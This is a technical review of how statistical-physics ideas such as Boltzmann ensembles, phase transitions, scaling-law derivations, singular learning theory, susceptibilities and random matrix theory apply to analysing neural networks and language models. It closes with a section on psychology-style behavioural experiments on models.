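Researchers can also estimate the couplings from recorded activations. They mark each activation as +1 or −1 according to whether it is above or below the neuron's usual level, then calculate how often each pair of neurons agrees. Many distributions would reproduce these averages. A maximum-entropy fit picks the most random one, to avoid adding assumptions beyond the measurements. That distribution always has the Boltzmann form, with one coupling for each pair and one extra term for each neuron. To find it, a computer raises the coupling of each pair that is more correlated in the recordings than in the model, lowers the coupling of each pair that is less correlated, and repeats until the correlations match.

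Neuroscientists have fitted couplings in this way to recordings from living neurons, whose wiring they usually don't know. Studies of trained artificial networks have mostly used the network's weights as the couplings, perhaps because the weights are already known. It is a mistake to read couplings fitted to a network's activity as its connections, as a small example shows.

Suppose units A and C are each connected to B but not to each other. Each agrees with B 90 percent of the time, so its correlation with B is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A and C agree with each other when both agree with B or both differ from it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time. Their correlation is therefore 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, which equals 0.8 × 0.8.

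Suppose someone records only A and C. For a pair of spins at T = 1, the correlation equals tanh(J), so the fit returns J = artanh(0.64) ≈ 0.76. This looks like a strong connection, but A and C are not directly connected. When B is also recorded, the fit gives 1.10 for both A and B and B and C, and 0 for A and C.

Neurons in the same layer of a network are like A and C. They have no direct connections but receive the same inputs, so a fit to one layer would contain many couplings. Recording more neurons helps only if they include the ones responsible for these couplings, and fitting 4,000 neurons already requires estimating almost eight million couplings. The fit may still be a good summary of which neurons tend to be active together. A better way to find out whether one neuron affects another is to look at the weights, or to change the first neuron's activation and see whether the second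 responds.

### When a change counts as a phase transition

In a model magnet where every spin interacts equally with every other, Hohm derives the average alignment m from the equation m = tanh(m/T). When T is above 1, the only solution is m = 0. As T falls below 1, the alignment grows from zero, reaching about 0.53 at T = 0.9. But a chain in which each spin interacts only with its two neighbours does not line up at any temperature above zero. Whether a system has a phase transition therefore depends on how its parts interact, not only on how many there are.

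A true jump or sudden bend appears only in the limit of infinite size, because the averages of a finite system are sums of a finite number of smooth terms and so vary smoothly with temperature. A bucket of water contains about 10²⁵ molecules, enough that nobody could measure the difference between its freezing and a true jump. A network or a text is much smaller, so the natural test is to repeat the measurement at several sizes and see whether the change gets sharper as size increases. The jump that Song and colleagues found in Pythia's training has not been tested this way.

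### Turning up the sampling temperature

Language models also have a temperature setting, T. Before drawing the next token at random, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" 0.2, then A is 3.5 times as likely as B at T = 1, about 12 times at T = 0.5, and 1.9 times at T = 2. This is Boltzmann's formula applied to one token at a time, given the tokens already written, rather than to a whole state at once.

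Small models repeat the same sentence indefinitely at low temperatures and write gibberish at high ones. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, asked whether a phase transition separates these two behaviors. They generated 10,000 texts for each temperature and text length with a Pythia model of 160 million weights, and replaced every word with its part of speech. They then measured how strongly the presence of a proper noun at one position correlates with the presence of another later in the text.

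At T = 0.4 the correlation fell to a positive value and stayed there, however far apart the words were. At T = 1 it fell slowly, as a power of the distance, and at T = 1.6 it fell faster. The sum of the correlations over all distances grew in proportion to the length of the text below T ≈ 1, and levelled off with increasing length above T ≈ 1. This is the right kind of test because the text length serves as the size of the system. The pattern was the same in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, and in small models trained on Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean and Spanish.

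Nakaishi and colleagues also argue that natural language itself sits at a critical point, the boundary between two phases, where physicists expect correlations to fall as a power of distance. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) use a made-up language to show that power-law correlations alone do not imply a critical point. They built texts of 1,024 tokens from a branching tree, in which a topic splits into subtopics and so on down to single tokens. They calculated the exact probability of each next token, without a neural network, and varied the sampling temperature. The correlations followed a power law at every temperature tested, and the exponent changed smoothly with temperature.

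This is because correlations multiply along the path that joins two tokens through the tree, as in the example of A, B and C. Doubling the distance between the tokens adds about two steps to the path, one up and one down. At 0.8 per step, each doubling therefore multiplies the correlation by about 0.64. A quantity that shrinks by the same factor with every doubling of distance follows a power law.

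This also weakens the test with text length. If correlations fall as a power of distance, their sum keeps growing with text length when the exponent is below 1 and levels off when it is above 1, so a smoothly changing exponent could produce the same switch. The behaviour at T = 0.4 is stronger evidence, because the correlation there stopped falling, which Kühn and Rosenow never saw in their language. They do not rule out a real transition in trained models. The evidence for a transition in small models is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that human language is critical is weaker. Nakaishi and colleagues support the claim about human language by showing that the model predicts real text best at T = 1, but training adjusts the weights to predict real text at that same temperature.

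*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition, which counts any sudden shift in a system's behaviour as a phase transition. The method compares the texts a model produces just below and just above each value of a setting, such as temperature, and looks for peaks in the difference. With one prompt and outputs of ten tokens, Pythia 70M had peaks at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5, and the paper describes frozen, sensible and random phases. The peaks show where the output changes fastest, but even a gradual change is fastest somewhere, and ten tokens is a very small system. Tests at several output lengths would be needed to show whether the peaks sharpen as the output gets longer.

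The method is useful for finding changes that nobody thought to look for. When Arnold and colleagues prompted the Pythia models with a bare number, the output changed abruptly between the prompts 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is that the tokenizer stores each number just below 2021 as one token and splits those from 2021 on into two. An abrupt change of this kind comes from the tokenizer's vocabulary rather than from many parts acting together.

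### Abilities that appear suddenly

The best-known abrupt changes in language models occur as the models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On some tasks, accuracy stayed at chance level across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

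Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of score may create the jump. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found that sharp rises in all-or-nothing scores became smooth curves under scores that give partial credit. For example, suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets 70 percent of tokens right answers about 3 percent of questions correctly. That share rises to about 35 percent at 90 percent token accuracy and about 90 percent at 99 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which a hidden score grows with the logarithm of model size and a pass mark turns it into a step from 0 to 1.

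Other researchers still treat the jumps as real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) compares the gains of GPT-3 and later large models to discontinuities found in very small ones. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats sudden changes in behaviour as real and important for safety, but adds that the mechanism behind an ability may develop gradually. A network can slowly build a general method for a task while it still relies on memorised answers, and its performance jumps when it switches to the general method. The paper uses "phase transition" broadly, without assuming a discontinuity.

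The choice of metric explains many of the reported jumps, but this doesn't show that every ability improves smoothly. A jump is better evidence of an abrupt change in ability if it also appears with different metrics, prompts and test questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking all three, as well as the mechanism.

The physicists' criterion is that a change gets sharper as the system grows. It can't be applied to most of these graphs, because the size of the system is already on the horizontal axis. One could instead plot an ability against training time for models of several sizes, using a score that gives partial credit, and see whether the rise is steeper in the larger models.

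For someone worried about dangerous abilities, a jump caused by all-or-nothing scoring can matter as much as any other jump, because such scores often reflect what a user can do with the model. For example, a program with one wrong line may not run. Schaeffer's argument is still encouraging, because if some underlying quantity improves smoothly, people may be able to measure it and predict the jump.

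### Predicting an exponent from the text

Scaling laws are the best evidence that methods from physics can predict how neural networks behave. The part of a language model's loss that more data can remove shrinks roughly as P^(−α), where P is the number of training tokens. Engineers normally find α by training many models and fitting a line. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead derives α from two properties of the text.

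One is how much context helps predict the next token. As a reader sees more of the preceding tokens, the uncertainty that further context could remove falls as n^(−γ), where n is the number of tokens seen. The other is how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with distance. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β).

The derivation takes three steps.

1. A correlation estimated from P tokens has a random error of about P^(−1/2), as in any survey. A model can learn from a correlation only if it is larger than this error, so n^(−β) must exceed P^(−1/2). The longest usable distance is therefore about n* = P^(1/(2β)).

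2. Assume that the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance. Then what it still gets wrong is mostly due to context beyond n*, and the removable loss is about (n*)^(−γ).

3. Substituting the first result into the second gives P^(−γ/(2β)), so α = γ/(2β).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88. When the data grow tenfold, the usable distance grows about 3.7 times and the removable loss falls by about 35 percent. The table gives the predictions for both text collections tested.

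| Text | γ | β | Predicted α |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

To test the predicted exponents, Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text and fitted an exponent to the losses. The 95 percent confidence intervals of the fitted exponents overlapped the predicted range when the fits used up to 10 of the first 12 data points for TinyStories and all 8 for WikiText. Later points should depart from the law, because the usable distance then approaches the longest context the model can read.

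The theory also predicts that learning curves for different context lengths will coincide once the axes are rescaled using γ and β. They did, and the match mostly got worse when the researchers used values of β outside the measured range. A LLaMA-style model was an exception, as its curves matched better with a lower β.

This result is impressive because the formula has no adjustable constant and could easily have been wrong. The WikiText prediction is rather loose, however, with an error of almost a fifth. Because counting every possible context is infeasible, Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of their best-trained models at each context length, rather than from the text alone. Different architectures gave nearly the same value, so it is reasonable to treat γ as a property of the text.

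The larger uncertainty is about scale. In these experiments the usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens and read contexts of more than 100,000. Nobody has shown that the same limit applies to them. The theory also applies only where data are the bottleneck, not where models are too small or have had too little computing time. Even where it holds, it predicts only an average loss. A developer would still not know which loss corresponds to passing a particular test, and so couldn't use the theory alone to predict the sudden appearance of an ability.

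### Carrying a learning rate from small models to large ones

The rule for rescaling learning rates with width is another prediction of this kind. As Winer and Hanin summarise it, the principle is to track averages over the neurons in each layer and require that the averages and their changes during training stay about the same size as the network grows.

Many training procedures change every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. A neuron with 256 inputs adds up 256 such changes, which mostly reinforce each other because training pushes them in a coordinated direction. A neuron with 4,096 inputs adds up 16 times as many, so the same learning rate moves its output about 16 times as far, which may make training unstable. Dividing the learning rate by 16 for these weights restores the original change in output. If the best learning rate for the small network was 0.01, the large one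 should use about 0.0006 for these weights. In practice, software applies the division automatically, so the engineer still enters 0.01.

Simon and colleagues compare this to how physicists rewrite a problem in quantities without units, so that one solution works for systems of many sizes. For example, a model ship in a tank can be used to study a real one if the right ratios are the same for both. The prediction is easy to test by training networks of several widths and checking whether the best learning rate changes. But it only concerns the learning rate, and two networks with well-chosen learning rates may learn quite different things.

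### Removing detail systematically

Predictions like these are possible because most details of a network have little effect on the quantity predicted. Physicists use a procedure called renormalisation to identify such details. They remove the finest parts of a system, work out what couplings the remaining parts need to behave as before, and repeat the process on the result.

Dropping B from the three units was one such step. It left A and C with a direct coupling of 0.76, which replaced B's effect. In a long chain of spins with couplings of 1.10, summing over every second spin gives a shorter chain with couplings of 0.76. Further rounds give 0.44, 0.17 and 0.03. On a large enough scale, the spins look independent, which is why the chain never lines up. In other systems, a round leaves one particular coupling unchanged. At that coupling, the system looks the same at every scale, which is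 the sign of a critical point. Features that grow from round to round are called relevant, and those that fade are called irrelevant.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, proposes building interpretability tools on this model. Existing tools already remove detail, but the researcher usually has to choose how much. For example, a sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a list of features whose length the researcher sets. A short list may have one feature for scientists, and a longer one may have separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert Mayer. Neither list is wrong, but the method doesn't show which is closer to the distinctions the network uses.

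Greenspan and colleagues want tools that find the network's own scales, rank features by how much they matter at a given scale, and show when it is safe to ignore the rest. The last of these would help with the objection that averages hide rare failures, because a bound on how much the discarded details could ever change the output would cover unusual prompts as well as typical ones. They ask for "guarantees—or at least diagnostics", but their paper sets out a research agenda and does not yet provide such a bound for a working language model.

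Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that modern networks are renormalisable in the strict sense, and they do not expect to find a single correct way to remove detail. Their clearest example is the diffusion model, a kind of image generator that starts from noise and adds coarse shapes before fine textures, but they call even this parallel incomplete.

The main obstacle is deciding which parts of a network are near enough to merge. Spins have positions, so their neighbours are obvious, but in a network "near" might mean neighbouring words, similar activations or adjacent layers. The paper warns that a poor choice could produce a simplified description in which everything interacts with everything else, and which is harder to understand than the original.

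## Treating weights as an ensemble

Training produces a single set of weights, but physicists can place it in an ensemble of every set the network could have had, giving more probability to sets that fit the data better. They can then ask how many other sets would have done about as well, and how the ensemble would shift if the data changed.

### Temperature and free energy

If L(w) is the average loss per example at weights w, and n is the number of examples, the ensemble gives w the probability

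p(w) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nβL(w))

This is the Boltzmann distribution again, with the total loss nL(w) as the energy and 1/β as the temperature. The factor φ(w), called the prior, is the probability of w before seeing any data. At β = 1, and with the loss language models normally use, the formula is also Bayes' rule, and p(w) is how strongly a statistician should believe in each setting of the weights after seeing n examples.

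If two settings of the weights have the same prior and losses of 0.100 and 0.101, the one with the lower loss is 2.7 times as probable with 1,000 examples and about 22,000 times as probable with 10,000. Raising the temperature tenfold brings the ratio back to 2.7.

No single setting matters much among so many, so physicists compare regions. At β = 1, the free energy of a region U is

F(U) = −ln ∫ φ(w) exp(−nL(w)) dw

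where the integral runs over U. The region's probability is proportional to exp(−F), so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. A region can have a low free energy because its loss is low or because it contains a great many good settings. Similarly, ice has a lower energy than water, but molecules can be arranged in far more ways in water, so ice melts once it is warm enough.

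### Counting the settings that work

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which gives a formula for the free energy when n is large. A statistical model is singular if, for example, many different weight settings compute the same function, as happens in neural networks. With a common type of neuron, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it doesn't change the function the network computes.

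Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the theory to the region around one trained network's weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the trained network's. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly as ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When λ is low, a lot of volume remains even when ε is very small, so many nearby settings work almost equally well.

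They illustrate this with two losses, each with two weights. For w₁² + w₂², the weights with a loss below ε fill a circle of area πε, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, the area shrinks as ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first area shrinks 10,000-fold and the second only tenfold. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but in a network it can be much smaller.

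The coefficient enters the free energy because n examples can barely distinguish settings whose average losses differ by less than 1/n. The volume of settings that close to the best one is about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of this is λ ln n. Adding the energy gives

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.090 and λ = 50. B fits better, but A is surrounded by a much larger volume of weights with nearly the same loss.

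| Examples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,361 | A |
| 42,600 | 4,367 | 4,367 | about equal |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 9,576 | B |

The loss term grows in proportion to n and the λ term only in proportion to log n, so with enough data the solution that fits better is always favoured. The odds shift abruptly, from more than 8,000 to 1 for A a thousand examples before the crossover to more than 8,000 to 1 for B a thousand examples after it. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, and if these favoured one solution by 10 units, the crossover would move by about 1,100 examples.

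### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in a space of a billion dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues estimate λ in four steps.

1. Start from the trained weights w* and record their loss.

2. Define an ensemble around w* by adding a penalty, (γ/2)|w − w*|², that keeps samples close by. Set β to 1/ln n, a fairly high temperature.

3. Draw samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the weights a little way down the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w*, and adds random noise.

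4. Average the loss over the samples, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400. If the trained network's loss is 2.000 and the samples average 2.010, the estimate is 724.

The estimate works as a count for the same reason that each independent motion of a gas molecule carries the same average energy. In a direction where the loss rises as a parabola, random noise raises the scaled loss by 1/2 on average, whether the parabola is steep or shallow. A direction where the loss rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

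Lau and colleagues found the estimator accurate on linear networks of up to 100 million weights, for which theory gives the true value. When they trained an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates of λ and better test accuracy, even though most of the training losses had fallen to zero. So λ can help distinguish networks that have the same training loss.

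### How an average responds to the data

A magnet's susceptibility is how much its average alignment changes in a weak magnetic field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, defined a similar quantity for networks, in which a small change to the data takes the place of the field. Suppose someone replaces a small fraction h of the training text with computer code. The ensemble shifts, and so does the average ⟨φ⟩ of any quantity φ that depends on the weights. (This φ is unrelated to the prior.) The susceptibility is

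χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where the derivative is taken at h = 0, ΔL is a network's loss on code minus its loss on the original text, and Cov is the covariance across the original ensemble.

The covariance appears because adding code multiplies each network's probability by exp(−nβhΔL), up to a constant, so networks that are bad at code become less probable. If those networks tend to have a high φ, the average φ falls. For example, suppose half the networks have ΔL = 0.1 and φ = 0.3, and the other half have ΔL = −0.1 and φ = 0.1. The covariance is 0.01, so χ = −0.01. With nβ = 100 and h = 0.01, the formula predicts that the average φ will fall from 0.20 to 0.19, and direct reweighting gives the same answer. A researcher can therefore predict the response from samples of the original ensemble, without retraining.

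Baker and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head, φ was the rise in the overall loss when only that head's weights varied. They also replaced "code" with a single token in a single context, which gives one susceptibility for every pair of head and token. A negative value suggests the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests it hinders that prediction.

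Their model had 3 million weights and 16 attention heads in two layers. The main pattern in the susceptibilities accounted for over 95 percent of the variance in each layer and was nearly the same for every head. It mostly distinguished the starts of words from their ends. The second pattern accounted for less than 2 percent, but it distinguished the heads of the induction circuit from the others. This circuit continues repeated phrases by finding what followed the same token earlier. The second pattern did this in all four training runs, which started from different random weights. A third pattern seemed to involve brackets, but this was less clear.

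Researchers had already found the induction circuit with other methods, so this was more a test of the method than a discovery. The susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the loss on each token or with the effect of deleting a head, so they provide information that those simpler measurements don't.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the same model through training and plotted each token as a point with its 16 susceptibilities as coordinates. The cloud of points thickened as the induction circuit formed. They also found a new structure, a "spacing fin" of space tokens that follow other spaces, arranged roughly by how many spaces precede them. They suggest that the model counts spaces, but have not worked out how. The fin may be partly due to the tokenizer, which often stores spaces as separate tokens.

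*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) grouped 780,000 tokens by their susceptibilities in a larger model, Pythia-14M, and found 510 clusters. Asterisks that mean multiplication fell into different clusters from those that mark italics, while variable names such as h, u and y fell into the same cluster when they followed a multiplication sign. Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a related model. The clusters also remained much more coherent than random groups of tokens when the team recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

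That is good evidence that the clusters are not accidents of one small model. But searching the larger models directly found only 241 to 358 clusters, although larger models presumably learn more patterns. Gordon and colleagues suspect, among other explanations, that sampling is harder in larger models. The method may therefore miss more patterns as models grow.

### Changing the data on purpose

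If susceptibilities predict how a network responds to data, it should be possible to choose data that produce a desired response. Wang and Murfet (2026) tried this in *Patterning* with networks that judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data included no strings like ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting each kind of parenthesis.

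Because both solutions have zero loss, their free energies differ only through λ. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find strings that would raise λ more for one solution than for the other, added such strings to the data, and trained 100 new networks on each version. They then tested the networks on the excluded strings, where a network that learned nesting scores near 1 and one that learned counting scores near 0. Networks trained on the original data averaged 0.310. Adding strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses lowered the average to 0.004, and all 100 networks learned to count. Adding strings that were expected to make counting harder raised the average to 0.497.

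These results are impressive because both rules classify all the added strings identically. However, according to the theory, the second set of strings should have raised λ for the counting solution, but λ fell for both solutions, and fell more for nesting. The networks shifted in the intended direction, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a formula that strictly holds only for tiny changes.

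The largest application is to a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. Such models often give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers, even when those answers are wrong. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, calculated how much each training example should count and retrained a 9-billion-parameter reward model accordingly. Over five runs, accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent on questions where the wrong answer had the favored style, and fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent where the right answer had it. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

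The model had become less dependent on style without becoming more accurate overall. This was roughly what the researchers intended, since their targets were worse results on easy questions and better results on hard ones. They took these targets from the same benchmark they used to measure the improvement, but the model lost only 1.4 points on a separate benchmark. The weights also worked on smaller and larger models of the same family without being recalculated, so they seem to reflect something about the data as well as the model.

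### Training is not sampling

All of this assumes that a trained network resembles a draw from the ensemble. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis rather than a theorem, though they count their own successful predictions as evidence for it.

One reason for doubt is that the formula for p(w) contains no learning rate, batch size or momentum, yet all three changed λ in the experiments of Lau and colleagues. Larger steps and smaller batches might add noise and so act like a higher temperature, but this explanation would require showing that the resulting distribution has the form of p(w).

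The parentheses networks raise another problem. When two solutions fit the data perfectly, the theory gives odds of about n^Δλ in favor of the one with the lower coefficient, where n is the number of training examples and Δλ is the difference between the coefficients. With 10,000 examples and a difference of only 1, the odds are 10,000 to 1. But training on the original data produced a mixture of the two solutions. Either their coefficients were almost equal, or accidents such as the random starting weights affected which one a network learned. The second explanation seems more likely, since the random start mattered in earlier experiments on the same task.

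The ensemble is still useful because it can correctly describe the region around a trained network, even if it gives the wrong probability that training will end up there.

### What the sampler measures

The surroundings are also hard to measure. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the estimates in Pythia-1B, which has a combined total of 144 attention heads and blocks of neurons. They first used interventions to identify 26 of these as a circuit for closing brackets, so they knew which parts mattered for that task without relying on the estimates.

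With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, and the sampled networks no longer made the same predictions as the trained one. When they strengthened the pull towards the trained weights enough to prevent this, the samples reflected little except the pull itself. Ji and colleagues therefore kept only samples that preserved the predictions. In that region, the loss was very nearly a simple parabola in every direction, for which the estimate is

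½ Σ cμᵢ / (1 + cμᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the curvature in direction i, and c increases with β and with how far the weights may move. A direction adds about 1/2 to the estimate if its curvature is well above 1/c, and almost nothing if its curvature is well below that. With curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01, the estimate is 0.75 at c = 1, 1.25 at c = 100 and 1.50 at c = 10,000.

In this example the estimate settles at 1.50. In Pythia-1B it was still growing at the largest c tested, one million, because the curvatures ranged from large to small without a gap. A single value of λ for such a model therefore depends partly on the settings chosen. Ji and colleagues also found that anything beyond ordinary curvature typically changed the estimate by only about 0.03 percent at c = 10,000, so curvature, a much older idea than singular learning theory, explained nearly all of the estimate in this region.

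The estimates were still somewhat related to what the components do. Across all 144 components, the rank correlation between a component's estimated λ and the effect of deleting it was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but 0.16 on brackets in natural text. This is one model and one task, but it is a reason not to assume that a high λ identifies an important component on ordinary text.

### One thermodynamic theory among several

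The physicists object that the large-n limit may be irrelevant to real networks. Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts that singular learning theory is exactly right for a fixed network with unlimited data. But a network has so many weights that the amount of data needed could, in the worst case, be exponentially large. The theory also requires the flat directions to be exactly flat, and almost any imperfection removes that flatness.

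A single weight can show the second problem. A loss of w⁴ has λ = 1/4, while a loss of w⁴ + 0.0001w² has λ = 1/2, however small the added term. But the added term is larger than w⁴ only when both are below 0.00000001, so the second loss behaves almost exactly like the first until n reaches about 100 million. The theory's limiting value of 1/2 would then be wrong for any experiment anyone is likely to run.

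Vaintrob gives two cases in which the theory fails to predict even the leading behaviour of the free energy. One is a network that learns addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Mean-field theory instead treats each neuron's incoming weights as an independent draw from a common distribution, and it predicts the experimental results. The free energy then depends on the shape of that distribution, not on the region around any one singular solution.

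The other case is approximating one weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Singular learning theory works here if the small singular values are exactly zero and a clear gap separates them from the rest. In trained networks, the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest, fall off gradually, roughly as a power of their position in that order, with an exponent of about 0.3 to 0.5. Pythia-1B's curvatures had no gap either.

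Vaintrob still praises many of the experiments, including those of Baker and colleagues, and objects only to the claim that singularities explain them. The formula for susceptibility supports this distinction, because it holds at any n and for any smooth or singular loss. Supporters of the singular theory can reply that it led them to compare the λ of two algorithms, and that changing the data based on this comparison changed what networks learned. This success supports using λ as a practical guide, but it does not show that the limit applies, because comparing two estimates made with the same settings can be useful even if neither has reached a limit.

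### Comparing weights with random numbers

Random matrix theory uses a different ensemble, made up of all matrices of a given shape whose entries are independent random numbers. This ensemble involves no loss or data. Researchers use it to judge which features of a trained weight matrix could be due to chance.

Let W be a matrix with N rows and M columns, where M is no larger than N. The eigenvalues of WᵀW/N are the squared singular values of W divided by N. If W is large and its entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, nearly all of these eigenvalues lie between (1 − √(M/N))² and (1 + √(M/N))². For 4,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this range is 0.25 to 2.25. An eigenvalue of 10 in a trained matrix of this size and scale would be a clear sign of structure from training. The few strong patterns in Barney and colleagues' digit networks stood out in a similar way.

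Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney found that many layers of large, well-trained networks have a heavy tail of eigenvalues rather than a bulk and a few outliers. In the tail, the number of eigenvalues near x falls off as a power law, x^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail, which they interpret as a sign that the layer has learned correlations at many scales. The gradual decline that Vaintrob describes would give an α of about 2 to 2.7 if it extended to the largest eigenvalues.

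They proposed α as a measure of model quality that needs neither training data nor test data. In 2021, with Serena Peng, they compared hundreds of published models and found that measures based on α were better than the overall size of the weights at ranking models of the same architecture and at telling well-trained models from poorly trained ones. When they analyzed models from a prediction contest, α worked well among networks of the same depth but could fail when they pooled networks of different depths. It is therefore more useful for comparing versions of one model than for choosing between unrelated ones.

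Martin and his coauthor Christopher Hinrichs proposed a theory in 2025 to explain why α should measure quality. According to the theory, which they derive from statistical mechanics, a layer learns ideally when α is close to 2. They call the theory semi-empirical because it takes the measured eigenvalues as an input rather than predicting them from the data and the training procedure. They tested its assumptions in detail on a small three-layer network, which is much smaller than the models the theory is meant to explain.

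A heavy tail also does not by itself prove learning, since a few very large entries in random positions can produce one. A simple check is to shuffle the entries of the matrix, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. If the tail remains, the sizes of the entries alone can explain it.

No measure based only on eigenvalues can guarantee that a network works. Rotating the outputs of one layer without adjusting the next leaves every eigenvalue unchanged, but the next layer then receives its inputs in the wrong directions, which makes the network's answers wrong. Ordinary training does not produce such networks, so α can still be informative about published models, though it would be a poor way to detect deliberately altered ones.

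## Psychological experiments on a model's behaviour

These measurements of a model's weights don't show how it will answer a question. An experimental psychologist would find out by asking the model many times under controlled conditions. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that do this with language models. Because the studies use only inputs and outputs, outsiders can run them on commercial models whose weights are secret, and a large model is no harder to study than a small one.

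The easiest approach is to ask a model about itself, as in a questionnaire. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that a model's answers about personality or morality change with the prompt, so answers given under one prompt may not describe the model in general. They have more confidence in experiments where different abilities would lead to different behaviour.

### A hypothesis and a control

A psychological experiment on a model starts from a falsifiable prediction that the model will do one thing if it has a certain ability and something else if it doesn't. For example, one test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, uses a story about a bag that contains popcorn but is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. The experimenter then asks the model what Sam thinks is in the bag. A model that keeps track of Sam's beliefs will answer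 "chocolate", and one that goes by the bag's actual contents will answer "popcorn".

Michal Kosinski gave models tests like this in 2023 and argued that theory of mind emerges once a model is large enough. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories, such as making the bag transparent so that Sam can see the popcorn. *Is Machine Psychology here?* (Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues, 2024) recounts that such trivial changes led to the opposite conclusion.

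The transparent bag is a control, a condition that rules out another explanation for the same behaviour. A model that has read many such stories may have learned to answer with whatever is on the label. It would then pass the original test but fail the one with the transparent bag. The two stories should otherwise match, because if the second were also longer, researchers couldn't tell whether the length or the transparent bag had changed the model's answer.

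Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, treat inference from behaviour as a Bayesian problem, whatever kind of system produces the behaviour. For the two explanations here, Bayes' rule is

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer | tracks beliefs) / P(answer | follows the label)

Suppose a model that tracks beliefs passes the original story 95 percent of the time, and a model that follows the label passes it 90 percent of the time. If the two are equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the probability that the model tracks beliefs only from 50 to 51 percent. If the pass rates with the transparent bag are 90 and 10 percent respectively, a pass on that version raises the probability to 90 percent.

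The odds before the test matter too, and Yax and Palminteri argue that they should depend on the model's "umwelt", a term biologists use for the world as a particular animal perceives it and acts in it. A bee's umwelt includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see. A language model receives tokens instead of letters, so a spelling test partly measures how the tokenizer split the words. Its training data also contains far more psychology than any child has read, which makes earlier exposure to the test much more likely.

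A failed test also needs interpretation, because the model may still have the ability being tested. People make mistakes in arithmetic they understand, so psychologists distinguish a person's performance on one occasion from their underlying competence. Similarly, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) note in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a model may write an explanation when the experiment requires a choice between two options. Such a response would count as a failure even if the model could choose correctly.

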